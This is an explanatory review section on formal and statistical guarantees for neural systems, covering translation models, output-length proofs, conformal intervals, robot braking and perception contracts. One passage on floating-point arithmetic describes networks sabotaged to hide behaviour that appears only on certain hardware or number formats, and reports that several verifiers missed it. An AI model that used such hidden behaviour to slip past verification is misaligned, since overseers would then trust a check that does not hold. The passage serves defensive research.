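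### Translation into formal languages

Some target languages have an exact definition. One is SysML v2, which an industry group standardised and engineers use to describe the parts of a machine and how they connect. A program called a conformance checker decides whether a description is valid. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, used such a checker to correct translations from English.

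Four language models each translated 151 English descriptions, for 604 cases in total. Whenever the checker rejected a translation, a program sent the error messages back to the model and prompted it for a new version, repeating this until the checker found no errors.

| Rounds of repair | Valid translations so far, out of 604 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 309 |
| 1 | 510 |
| 2 | 570 |
| 3 | 593 |
| 4 | 602 |
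| Up to 7 | 604 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced valid translations for 83% of the descriptions on its first attempt, while the other three models did so for 39% to 42%. All four eventually reached 100%.

Constrained decoding with the language's grammar would not have been enough to satisfy the checker. Of the 604 first drafts, 369 followed the grammar, but the checker still rejected 60 of those. The checker also tests rules that apply across the whole description, such as that every part mentioned has a definition. A context-free grammar can't express such a rule for names the writer can invent.

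The loop accepts a translation only when the checker reports no errors, so every accepted translation is free of errors the checker can detect. The guarantee that the loop will reach such a translation is only statistical. From 604 successes, LaVoie and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 0.5% of similar cases. Their calculation treats the cases as independent, although each description appears four times. If models tend to fail on the same descriptions, the study has closer to 151 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 2%. When errors persisted from one round to the next, the model had usually left the faulty passage unchanged.

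LaVoie and colleagues did not assess whether the valid descriptions matched the English ones.

Translation into a programming language can use a stricter mask instead of a repair loop. Many programming languages give each value a type, such as number or text, and reject programs that mix types incorrectly. A context-free grammar doesn't catch these errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a mask that catches them for a large part of TypeScript.

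The method has to look ahead. Suppose the program needs text, and the model has written the name of a variable that holds a number. The method should not forbid this immediately, because the model may next add a command that converts the number to text. The method therefore searches for a series of operations that leads from the type the model has written to the type the program needs, and forbids a token only if it finds none.

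The mask reduced compilation errors by more than half in tasks that included writing programs and translating them from another language. It also somewhat increased the number of programs that worked correctly. Some errors remained, partly because the model could still run out of tokens before completing a program.

### Learning to generate from examples alone

Every method so far needs someone to supply a grammar or a checker. For natural languages, it would be better if a system could learn to avoid ungrammatical sentences just from reading grammatical ones. Mathematicians have used a simple game to study what is possible in principle.

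The game starts with a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. Each language is a set of sentences. A teacher secretly picks one language and shows the learner only sentences from it, one at a time and in any order, so that every sentence in the language eventually appears. The teacher never says which sentences are ungrammatical.

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked whether the learner could eventually name the right language and never change its guess. For many lists of candidate languages, it can't. Suppose the "sentences" are whole numbers. One candidate contains all whole numbers, including the negative ones, and the others contain all numbers from −1 upwards, from −2 upwards, and so on. The teacher shows numbers from −1 upwards until the learner guesses that language, then adds −2 and waits for the learner to guess the language from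 −2 upwards, and so on. If this continues forever, the teacher shows every whole number, so the first candidate is the right one, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new sentences that belong to the language, rather than name the language. After some finite time, it must never make another mistake. In the example, the learner can easily do this by adding 1 to the largest number it has seen, which gives a new number that belongs to every language still possible.

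They proved that the learner can succeed for every list of infinite languages, including lists for which Gold's task is impossible. They call a candidate critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. As time passes, the learner considers more of the list, and it always generates from the last critical candidate it has found.

To see why this works, suppose the true language is the seventh on the list. Any earlier candidate that lacks one of its sentences drops out when the teacher shows that sentence. The earlier candidates that remain must contain the whole true language, so the seventh becomes critical and stays critical. Any later critical candidate lies entirely within the seventh, so all its sentences are correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also showed that the learner can do this using only a test of whether a given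 sentence belongs to a given candidate.

The result does not give a translation system a usable guarantee. The learner can't tell when it has made its last mistake, and in general there is no limit on how many examples it needs first. The theorem also assumes that the examples contain no errors, which isn't true of the text that language models learn from. And the learner only has to produce some new grammatical sentence, whereas a translation system has to produce one with a particular meaning.

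The algorithm may also produce an ever smaller part of the language. In the example with numbers, the learner never names a number below those it has seen. To cover the whole language, it would have to try −5 after seeing nothing lower than −3, which might be a mistake.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a learner often can't both avoid all mistakes and cover the whole language. For a broad class of learners, including models that predict the next token, doing both is about as hard as Gold's original task. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) found that a learner that must eventually stop making mistakes can always produce at least half of the sentences, counted along a fixed list of the whole language, and that no algorithm can guarantee more. The sentences it leaves out may include the one a translator needs.

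## What can be guaranteed about a translation model that already exists?

Most people who use a translation model did not build it, and for many languages nobody has written a grammar precise enough for constrained decoding. Users can still try to prove something about the existing model. One useful property, which requires no linguistics, is that the output ends within K tokens for every input in a given set.

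A translation model that generates text for too long wastes computation and can break other software that expects a short text. The property is whether the model finishes before the system cuts it off.

### Output length

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, developed a way to prove such a limit. In the models they studied, each token becomes part of the input for the next step. The system uses greedy decoding, which means it always picks the token with the highest score, and it stops when the end token scores highest. To make this a single verification problem, they unrolled the network, copying it K times, once for each step.

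Mixed-integer programming, described earlier for ReLUs, can represent each copy. The new part was linking each copy to the next. Every possible token gets a variable that is 0 or 1. Exactly one variable must be 1, and inequalities ensure that it belongs to the token with the highest score. The next copy's input is the sum of each variable times the list of numbers that represents its token, which equals the chosen token's list because all the other terms are 0.

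The solver then looks for an input that keeps the model writing. At each of K steps, it subtracts the end token's score from the highest score among the other tokens, and it searches for the input that makes the smallest of these K differences as large as possible. If this maximum is negative, the end token scores highest at some step for every input.

Suppose a tiny model takes a number x between 0 and 1. The end token always scores 0.3. The only other token scores x at the first step and half its previous score at each later step. When x = 1, its score exceeds the end token's by 0.7 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, then falls 0.05 below it at the third. No other input gives it a higher score at the third step, so the model always stops after at most two words.

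Wang and colleagues obtained their proofs for an image-captioning model, not a translator. The model takes a picture of one to three handwritten digits and lists them. They tried to prove that slight changes to the pixels could not make the list longer than the correct one, and gave the solver 30 minutes per picture. The solver succeeded when the permitted changes were small, but often ran out of time when they were larger.

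For translation, they found very long outputs instead. They took 100 German sentences that a model had translated into English in at most 75 tokens each, and replaced 30% of the German tokens at random. Of a million altered inputs, 79 produced translations longer than 100 tokens. The longest output in their random tests had 312 tokens and came from an altered six-token sentence. A guided search found such inputs much more often, and the outputs often repeated one word many times.

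These inputs were mostly nonsense, but they show that a limit of 100 tokens does not hold for this model if the input set includes all such replacements. The limit might hold for ordinary German sentences, though that set is hard to define.

The method would also be hard to extend to this translator. Its network uses curved functions, which a mixed-integer program can only approximate. The digit model chooses between only ten digits and the end token, whereas a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 50 steps would require 1.5 million variables for the choice of tokens alone.

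### Outputs that never end

Some systems may never stop generating text. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proved that whether a system stops can depend on how it picks its tokens, even when the model itself gives endless texts a probability of zero.

If the system samples from the model's full distribution, a small minimum chance of stopping at each step is enough to make the text end with probability 1. If the end token always has a probability of at least 1%, the chance that the text is still going after 1,000 tokens is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the number of tokens grows.

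But most systems exclude unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling picks from the k most probable, and nucleus sampling picks from the smallest group whose total probability exceeds a set threshold. If the end token always ranks below the cut-off, the system never picks it. Welleck and colleagues built a network where this happens every time. Beam search, which develops several promising outputs at once, can fail in the same way.

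They proved that output from top-k and nucleus sampling ends with probability 1 if the end token is always kept among the candidates, because the system then picks it at least as often as the model alone would. This works for an existing model of any size, as long as the values in its last hidden layer are bounded, which common designs ensure.

Guaranteeing that greedy decoding ends requires changing the model. Welleck and colleagues replaced the last layer with one that calculates the end token's probability as 1 minus a product. Each step multiplies the product by another factor of at most 1 − ε, so the probability of ending rises at every step. With ε = 0.001, the product falls below one half by step 693 at the latest. The end token is then more probable than all the others together, so greedy decoding selects it.

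This limits the length of the translation for every possible input, without a verifier. But someone has to retrain the model, and the retrained model can't finish a translation that needs more than 692 tokens.

When the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, continued Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding, 37.9% of its texts had not finished after 500 tokens. With the new layer and ε = 0.0025, which forces an end within 277 tokens, every text finished. However, the model became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 20.9 to 27.3. A translation model may have less trouble stopping, since the source text limits what there is to write.

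### Bounding the chance of a bad output

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, handles properties of the text itself. Given a model, one input and a checker, it calculates bounds on the probability that the model's output passes the check. The checker can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same finished output.

BEAVER explores the possible outputs as a tree that starts from the empty text and adds a token at each branch. Multiplying the model's token probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text so far. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable text it hasn't yet processed. It runs the checker if the text is finished, and otherwise runs the model to find the continuations.

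To illustrate, suppose a model translates a German sentence about sleeping dogs, and the checker is a grammar checker.

1. At the start, BEAVER has explored nothing, so the chance of a passing output lies between 0 and 1.
2. It finds the output "the dogs sleep", with probability 0.85, and the checker accepts it. The chance is now between 0.85 and 1.
3. It finds "the dogs sleeps", with probability 0.05, and the checker rejects it. The remaining 0.10 is unexplored.
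4. If everything unexplored fails, the chance of a passing output is 0.85. If everything unexplored passes, it is 0.95. The true value must lie between the two.

The bounds are correct whenever the search stops, and searching longer can only bring them closer together. BEAVER needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can handle much larger models than the verifiers in the second section, which have to follow ranges of values through the network's layers. However, each result covers only a single input.

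Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The checkers looked for leaked email addresses, insecure program code and toxic language. A prompt counted as safe if the output had at least a 90% chance of passing, and as risky otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER could classify in two of the tasks.

| Model | Code: safe | Code: risky | Code: undecided | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: undecided |
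|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 103 | 143 | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59 | 117 | 124 | 1 | 281 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 120 | 161 | 0 | 262 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 97 | 146 | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 | 155 | 120 | 1 | 279 | 20 |

The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters. The prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad outputs, so the high counts of risky prompts don't describe ordinary use. Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that draws random outputs and adds up their probabilities, partly because that method can draw the same output twice, which adds no information.

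None of the tasks was translation, and the outputs were at most 32 tokens long. Length is a serious obstacle. Suppose the most probable token always has a probability of 0.9. The most probable text of 30 tokens then has a probability of 4%, but one of 150 tokens, about a paragraph, has a probability of about 1 in 7 million. In the code and toxicity tests, BEAVER stopped exploring any text whose probability had fallen to 0.001, which would happen after 66 tokens in this example. If every output were a full paragraph, BEAVER would never reach the end of one, and the bounds would stay at 0 and 1.

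The bounds also depend on the checker. If a grammar checker misses a wrong ending, BEAVER counts that output as a pass. The bounds apply only to a system that samples from the model's full distribution, which excludes methods such as top-k sampling. With greedy decoding, each input has only one output, so running the translator and the checker once shows whether that input's translation passes.

To cover many inputs, engineers can combine BEAVER with sampling. If they drew 299 source sentences at random and proved for each that the translation has at least a 90% chance of passing, they could state with 95% confidence that this holds for more than 99% of the sentences they drew from. Wadhwa and colleagues used the same idea to measure risk in the privacy task. They found with 95% confidence that every model had more than a 10% chance of leaking an address in at least 42% of the contexts they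 drew from.

### Intervals for translation quality

Simple checkers cannot detect many translation errors, such as a wrong meaning, so researchers train networks to predict the score a human judge would give a translation. Conformal prediction, explained earlier, can turn the predicted score into an interval that contains the judge's score with a chosen probability.

In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins (2023) did this for COMET, a network that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a human translation. They started from existing estimates of the network's uncertainty, which were often far too low. One method runs the network 100 times with different units switched off and measures how much the score varies. Its 90% intervals contained the judge's score only 24% of the time. The conformal procedure raised this to 90% by making the intervals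 eight times as wide.

The average width of these intervals was 2.6 times the standard deviation of the judges' scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, a fixed interval 3.3 standard deviations wide would contain 90% of them without any prediction. The guarantee holds, but the intervals are too wide to be very informative about a single translation.

The 90% is also an average over all 16 language pairs in the test. The table shows six of them, with uncertainty calculated the same way.

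| Language pair | Scores inside the interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 98.3% | 89.0% |
| English to German | 97.1% | 90.2% |
| English to Polish | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| German to English | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Russian to English | 82.8% | 89.6% |
| Tamil to English | 80.9% | 90.1% |

To correct the imbalance, Zerva and Martins calculated a separate interval width for each language pair from that pair's recorded cases. This requires enough human scores for every pair.

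Zerva and Martins had less success correcting for differences in quality. For translations that the judges scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, which users most need to catch, the intervals contained the true score less than half the time. The same correction would require sorting new translations by their true quality, which nobody knows yet, so they sorted them by predicted quality instead. Coverage of the worst translations improved but stayed far below 90%, probably because a bad translation with a good predicted score ends up in the wrong group.

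COMET, as they used it, needs a human translation for comparison, so it can't assess a new text without one. Giovannotti (2023) avoided this in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* by predicting scores from the source and the translation alone. His method gives the probability that a score falls below any threshold. On the 100-point scale he used, scores of 50 or less mean major mistakes or worse. If the method gives each translation in a group an 80% chance of scoring below 50, about 80% of them should do so.

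In tests on six language pairs, the error rates of his intervals differed from the intended rates by at most 2 percentage points on average. But he had first shuffled the data so that the recorded cases and the test cases came from the same mixture, which a translation service can't do with texts it hasn't received yet. Without shuffling, the results were worse.

Even a perfect interval covers only the rating that judges would give a translation. Judges often disagree about the same translation, as the WMT figures in the previous section show.

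### Sending uncertain translations to a person

A translation service could release only the translations it is fairly sure about and send the rest to a person. The share that it must hold back has a lower limit, which *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives. If a share μ of all outputs are wrong and at most a share α of the released ones may be, the service must hold back at least

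(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Suppose 20% of translations contain a serious error and the operators want at most 5% of released translations to contain one. They must hold back at least 15.8% of all translations, even if they can identify every wrong one. If the score used to select translations is less accurate, they must hold back more. For example, if only half of the translations held back are wrong, they must hold back a third of the total. Lowering the 15.8% minimum requires a better translation model, not more data or better statistics.

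It also matters which error rate the target limits. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a paper on text classification, limits the share of all inputs that receive a wrong automatic answer. If that limit is 5% and the system answers only 20% of inputs, a quarter of its answers could be wrong. In the same study, a single threshold for all languages missed the target in the harder ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but some languages then needed much more human work than others.

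The closest work to translation is *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), on translating English instructions into temporal logic, the notation from the first section. Its method can be added to any translator of this kind. It screens each instruction, calculates two scores for the meaning of the resulting formula, and either returns the formula or abstains. Conformal risk control sets the threshold, so the guarantee again holds on average over instructions like the recorded ones.

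*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal methods to medical summaries to limit missed errors without giving doctors too much to review. Nobody seems to have published a comparable guarantee for translation between natural languages. The same statistical methods would apply, but someone would have to decide which translations count as wrong and label several hundred for each language pair.

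### Metamorphic testing

Developers can also look for errors without knowing the right translation. In metamorphic testing, they change a source sentence in a controlled way, translate both versions and check whether the two translations are related as expected. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared five such tests.

| Test | Change to the source | What should happen |
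|---|---|---|
| SIT | Replace a word with another of the same type | The translation keeps its sentence structure |
| CAT | Replace a word with one of similar meaning | The rest of the translation stays similar |
| Purity | Take out a noun phrase and translate it alone | The phrase gets a similar translation |
| CIT | Add an optional phrase | The original structure remains |
| PatInv | Change the meaning or remove an important word | The translation changes |

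A broken rule is only a sign of a possible error. Translations that used different words with the same meaning caused 72.5% of CAT's false alarms in a test of Google Translate from English into Chinese. The tests also miss errors. SIT, for example, accepts a translation with the right structure but the wrong meaning.

Xie and colleagues reduced both problems by matching each group of related words in one translation to its counterpart in the other and comparing their meanings. This raised the F1 score by an average of 29.9% across three translation systems. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of violations found.

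Like falsification, described in the first section, metamorphic testing provides neither a guarantee nor a failure rate, no matter how many sentences pass. If a model always translates the "bank" of a river as a financial institution, both translations contain the same mistake and the test misses it.

### Robustness to changed words

A robustness proof like those for image classifiers might show that a typing error or a synonym never spoils a translation. So far, researchers have measured this robustness in translation models but have not proved it. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), for example, proposes two measures of how much a translation changes when the source text changes.

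It is also hard to say what the proof should show, because an unchanged translation can be a mistake. *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs* (2019) describes an English–German transformer that kept the same translation after several words of the source were changed. In one example, "undiscovered" became the nonsense "undsubmitted covered". A translation should change when, and only when, the meaning of the source changes, so stating the property precisely would require a definition of meaning.

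Randomised smoothing, one of the statistical methods for language models in general, runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, altering only a few words of the input can't change it. This suits a classifier with a handful of labels, but a translation model may produce a different sentence for every copy, so there may be no majority to rely on.

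No published proof seems to cover a modern transformer translator over a wide range of inputs, except for properties that the decoding procedure or the last layer enforces, such as that the output follows a grammar or eventually ends. Wadhwa and colleagues consider existing neural-network verifiers unable to handle text generation, which combines random choices with many runs of the network. Even for tasks without text generation, the transformers in the verification contest were far smaller than modern translators.

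An engineer can test every input if the set is small enough. If a sentence has 20 words and each has five possible synonyms, replacing one word gives 100 variants. With greedy decoding, translating all 100 and checking each result proves that the translator passes the check on all of them. Replacing two words gives 4,750 more variants, which is still practical. If any number of words may change, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants, which is too many to test.

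## When can a proved property still fail in the real world?

A proof applies to a mathematical model, which includes equations for the machine and assumptions about its sensors, computer and surroundings. If any of these equations or assumptions is wrong, the proved property can fail even though the proof is correct.

### Dynamics

Suppose a robot travels at 2 m/s and is modeled as braking at 1 m/s². An engineer can use the stopping-distance barrier from earlier to prove that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it starts braking 2 m away. On a wet floor, the robot may brake at only 0.8 m/s². It then needs 2.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a braking rate that the robot can't reach on that floor.

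The engineer can fix the proof by covering a range of braking values instead of one. The robot then has to behave as if its braking were always at the weakest value in that range.

| Weakest braking covered | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Highest safe speed with 2 m of free space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 2 m | 2 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 2.5 m | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s² | 10 m | 0.9 m/s |

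Preparing a robot for 0.2 m/s² cuts its speed through a crowded room by more than half, even on a dry floor. The range may still be too narrow. If a robot prepared for 0.5 m/s² meets a floor that allows only 0.4 m/s², it again hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

If weaker braking is always more dangerous, the engineer only has to consider the weakest braking. For a walking robot, too little friction can make a foot slip and too much can make it catch, so no single value is the worst case. A verifier can treat friction as another dimension of the problem, but this makes an already difficult calculation harder.

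As with the adaptive shields described earlier, measurements can narrow the range. *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems* splits the robot's motion into a known part, an unknown part and random noise. It estimates the unknown part from measurements, with error bounds that are narrow where the robot has collected data and wide elsewhere. From these bounds it calculates the lowest and highest probability of each move between regions of the map. It then looks for a loop that the robot can keep driving to collect more data without breaking its specification.

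The guarantee holds only if the error bounds contain the true values, which they do with high confidence but not certainty. The method also assumes that the unknown part depends only on the robot's state. If someone mops the floor after the robot has measured it, the old bounds may be wrong.

### Perception

The braking proof also assumes that the robot knows how far away the obstacle is. Many robots use a neural network to estimate this distance from camera images. Nobody can prove that such a network detects every pedestrian, because "the image shows a pedestrian" has no formal definition. An image is a list of brightness values, and a pedestrian may be half hidden behind a car or reflected in a shop window.

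A perception contract avoids the need for a definition by limiting the difference between the network's estimate and the true value. Suppose the estimated distance is never more than 0.3 m off. If the robot starts braking when the estimate falls to 2.3 m, the true distance is at least 2 m, which is enough to stop without a collision on a dry floor, even if every estimate is slightly wrong.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function that gives, for each true state, a set of estimates. It must meet two conditions:

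- Conformance: the real perception system's estimate always belongs to this set, in every state and environment covered.
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement whichever estimates from the set the controller receives.

Correctness involves only the contract, the controller and the equations of motion, so engineers can prove it with the reachability methods described earlier. Conformance depends on cameras, networks and weather, and they have to estimate it from samples.

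Li and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. On its way down, the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. Their algorithm looks for lighting conditions in which it does:

1. It samples about 40,000 combinations of aircraft state and lighting, and runs the perception system on each.
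2. It fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates, here at least 91%.
3. It computes every state the aircraft could reach under this contract. If they all lie inside the boxes, the search is over.
4. If some lie outside, it divides the starting states into smaller sets, drops lighting conditions that cause large errors, and fits a new contract.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a range of lighting for which the contract meets the correctness condition. The range excludes some conditions with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. The aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30 simulated landings within the range, but left them in eight of ten landings outside it.

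But the contract did not hold for every image. It contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates and 98.6% of those in the 30 landings. An average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract, and the proof holds only if none do. The landings probably succeeded because the aircraft could correct its course when better estimates followed. Without the proof, 30 successes show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of such landings fail.

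In a second simulation, a drone with 12 state variables flew through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive to these conditions that Li and colleagues aimed for a contract containing only 70% of the estimates. All 20 flights within the accepted range succeeded, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

There is less evidence from real aircraft. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) report that a real quadcopter landed safely with a learned error bound, while a control algorithm without the bound failed. An article from the science magazine *Quanta*, republished in *Nautilus*, says the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. It also says that in simulations Boeing had seen better alignment before landing, and that the company planned to try the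 method on an experimental aeroplane. The article's figures run to August 2023, and no results from Boeing's planned flight seem to have appeared since.

Outsiders often can't tell when results like these apply. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on image collections for automated landing, studies in this field typically use proprietary images or a single simulator, and rarely describe in detail the conditions they cover.

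Engineers can also use the error bound while a system runs. If the robot estimates a distance of 2.3 m with an error of at most 0.3 m, the true distance is between 2 and 2.6 m, and the controller can act as if it were 2 m. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) did this for a simulated car's cruise control, using ranges learned from data. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system had behaved unsafely. The task took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 scenarios because the learned ranges didn't always contain the true state.

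### Arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it calculates 1000 + 1 − 1000 from left to right, it rounds 1001 to 1000 and gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1.

Computers usually keep only about 7 or 16 digits of each number, so when a network adds up many numbers, the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. Graphics processors split each sum among parallel units, so that order can vary between machines and even between runs. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network calculations despite the resulting differences, also attributes them to software that merges several operations into one.

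In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* tested eight verifiers on networks sabotaged to behave differently on different computers. One network classified 98.1% of handwritten digits correctly in one number format and 0.1% in another. In other networks, the order of additions triggered the change, and this order varied with the software, the processor and the number of images processed at once. Each verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

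Ordinary networks are much less vulnerable to rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a verifier that uses a limit on how quickly a network's scores can change. For example, if the top score's lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change in the image, a lead above 0.6 proves that no change of up to 0.3 alters the classification. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false proofs only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search found none at the sizes researchers normally test, 0.141 to 0.3. When Murray altered the parameters to magnify rounding errors, the same search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the proofs.

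If a network was trained honestly and satisfies the proved property by a comfortable margin, rounding errors are less of a concern than physical conditions such as a wet floor. They matter more when the network comes from someone the engineer doesn't trust, or when the computer keeps very few digits to save time.

Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* explains that the organisers did this after some tools reported missing or incorrect outputs. A proof covers too many inputs to run one by one, so engineers need other ways to check it.

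One remedy is to make the computer do its operations in a fixed, known order. A verifier can then follow the same order and rounding rules, and widen its bounds to allow for each rounding. Software libraries for this exist, but *TAO* notes that they run more slowly and take more engineering work. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the same number of decimal places for every value, also helps because its rounding errors have a known limit. Widening the bounds is not enough if the order is unknown. The verifier described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) rounds every bound outwards, but its guarantee covers only the network as computed with exact arithmetic.

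Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead. In the example, the lead must exceed 0.6 plus an allowance for the worst rounding error. The table shows the share of test images that a network classified correctly and for which the verifier proved that small changes wouldn't matter.

| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | With Murray's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 79.1% |
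| Small colour photographs | 36.0% | 27.5% |

These figures are for networks that calculate with about seven digits of precision. With 16 digits, the allowance did not weaken the results. Murray assumes standard rounding rules, so the proof does not cover processors or specialised code that depart from them.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes an earlier verifier, GPUPoly, that was meant to cover every order of operations, which doubled the memory it needed. In Murray's tests with seven digits, GPUPoly's share for the colour photographs fell from 41.3% to 3.0%. *No Soundness in the Real World* also proves that the kind of widening GPUPoly uses can still miss possible results.

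### Starting conditions and other agents

A proof that assumes a robot starts at least 2 m from an obstacle doesn't apply to one that starts 1.9 m away, which would hit the obstacle at about 0.4 m/s. Larger departures from the assumed conditions can have much worse results, especially for learned policies, because Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance outside the training conditions among their known weaknesses.

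Assumptions about other people can also fail. Suppose the proof covers only people who walk towards the robot at up to 1.6 m/s. The robot takes two seconds to stop. In that time it travels 2 m and the person walks up to 3.2 m, so it starts braking when they are 5.2 m apart. Someone running at 3 m/s would reach the robot after about 1.2 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.8 m/s.

### Checking premises at run time

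If the premises are explicit, the robot can check many of them as it works. Each check has gaps of its own.

| Premise | Possible check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes provide at least 0.8 m/s² | Brake hard for a moment and measure the change in speed | A wet patch further ahead |
| The distance estimate is within 0.3 m | Compare it with a second sensor | Fog that affects both sensors in the same way |
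| People move at up to 1.6 m/s | Track the speed of everyone in view | Someone running round a corner |
| The nearest obstacle is at least 2 m away at the start | Measure the distance before setting off | A glass door that the sensors don't detect |

The robot has to brake hard in the test, because gentle braking at 0.3 m/s² slows it equally on wet and dry floors. The test also has to come early. A robot that first detects the wet floor during an emergency stop, 2 m from the obstacle, can't avoid the collision. If it detects the wet floor sooner, it can slow down to 1.7 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 2 m. Fulton and Platzer's second monitor, described earlier, compares the model with the observed motion in this way.

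Errors in perception are harder to notice because the robot has no true value to compare its estimate with. One landing system that *LARD 2.0* mentions uses a technique from satellite navigation, where receivers use more satellites than they need and check whether the signals are consistent. A camera system can do the same with extra points on the runway. If one point doesn't fit the position calculated from the others, the network has probably misplaced it. But if the network has mistaken a road for the runway, all the points may fit the same wrong position.

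### Can anyone certify the premises?

A sceptic can argue that premises about the real world can never be certified. For example, only measurements can show that floors provide enough grip, and nobody can measure every future floor. On this view, a proof only moves the uncertainty from the robot's behaviour to the premises. The objection is even stronger for general AI systems, whose surroundings are much harder to model. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, works with Mitra's group on perception contracts, but he said in the *Quanta* article that Nautilus republished that most errors happen when people think they know something and are wrong.

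Supporters of proofs can reply that explicit premises are easier to test than a whole system. A team can measure braking on 50 floors, including the most slippery ones it can find. If the grip is sufficient, the proof covers every route and every arrangement of stationary obstacles on those floors, whereas trials of the whole robot could cover only a sample. After an accident, investigators can also check each premise to find out which failed.

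The proof also lets an engineer combine test results for its separate premises. Suppose tests indicate that braking falls below the assumed range in one hour of operation out of 10,000, that the sensing error exceeds its limit in one out of 1,000, and that a person moves too fast in one out of 2,000. If the proof rules out collisions whenever all three premises hold, a collision can happen in at most 1.6 hours out of 1,000. Better sensing would reduce this bound the most. However, the bound is not a formal guarantee, and it is only as reliable as the three estimates. To show that the sensing error exceeds its limit in fewer than one hour out of a million, testers would need about three million hours without such an error, by the zero-failure bound.

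The calculation also leaves out any premise that nobody thought of. For example, the robot may tip over if it brakes hard while carrying a tall load. A proof about stopping distances has no premise about the load, so a monitor that checks the proof's premises would not check the load.

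## How far is avoiding a class of mistakes from being correct?

A proof can have true premises and still guarantee very little. A robot that stays parked never drives into anything, and a translator that answers every input with "The dog sleeps" never breaks a rule of English grammar. Both satisfy their properties trivially, without attempting the task.

A robot can avoid unsafe states without doing its task, because a parked robot is already safe and can stay parked. A grammar check examines only the output, so a translation system can pass it without using the source text.

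Trained systems can end up close to such solutions. Fulton and Platzer's shielded car, described earlier, never crashed, but it usually fell too far behind the car it was meant to follow.

### The freezing robot

A robot that avoids every path it judges unsafe can become useless in a crowd. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the robot's planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

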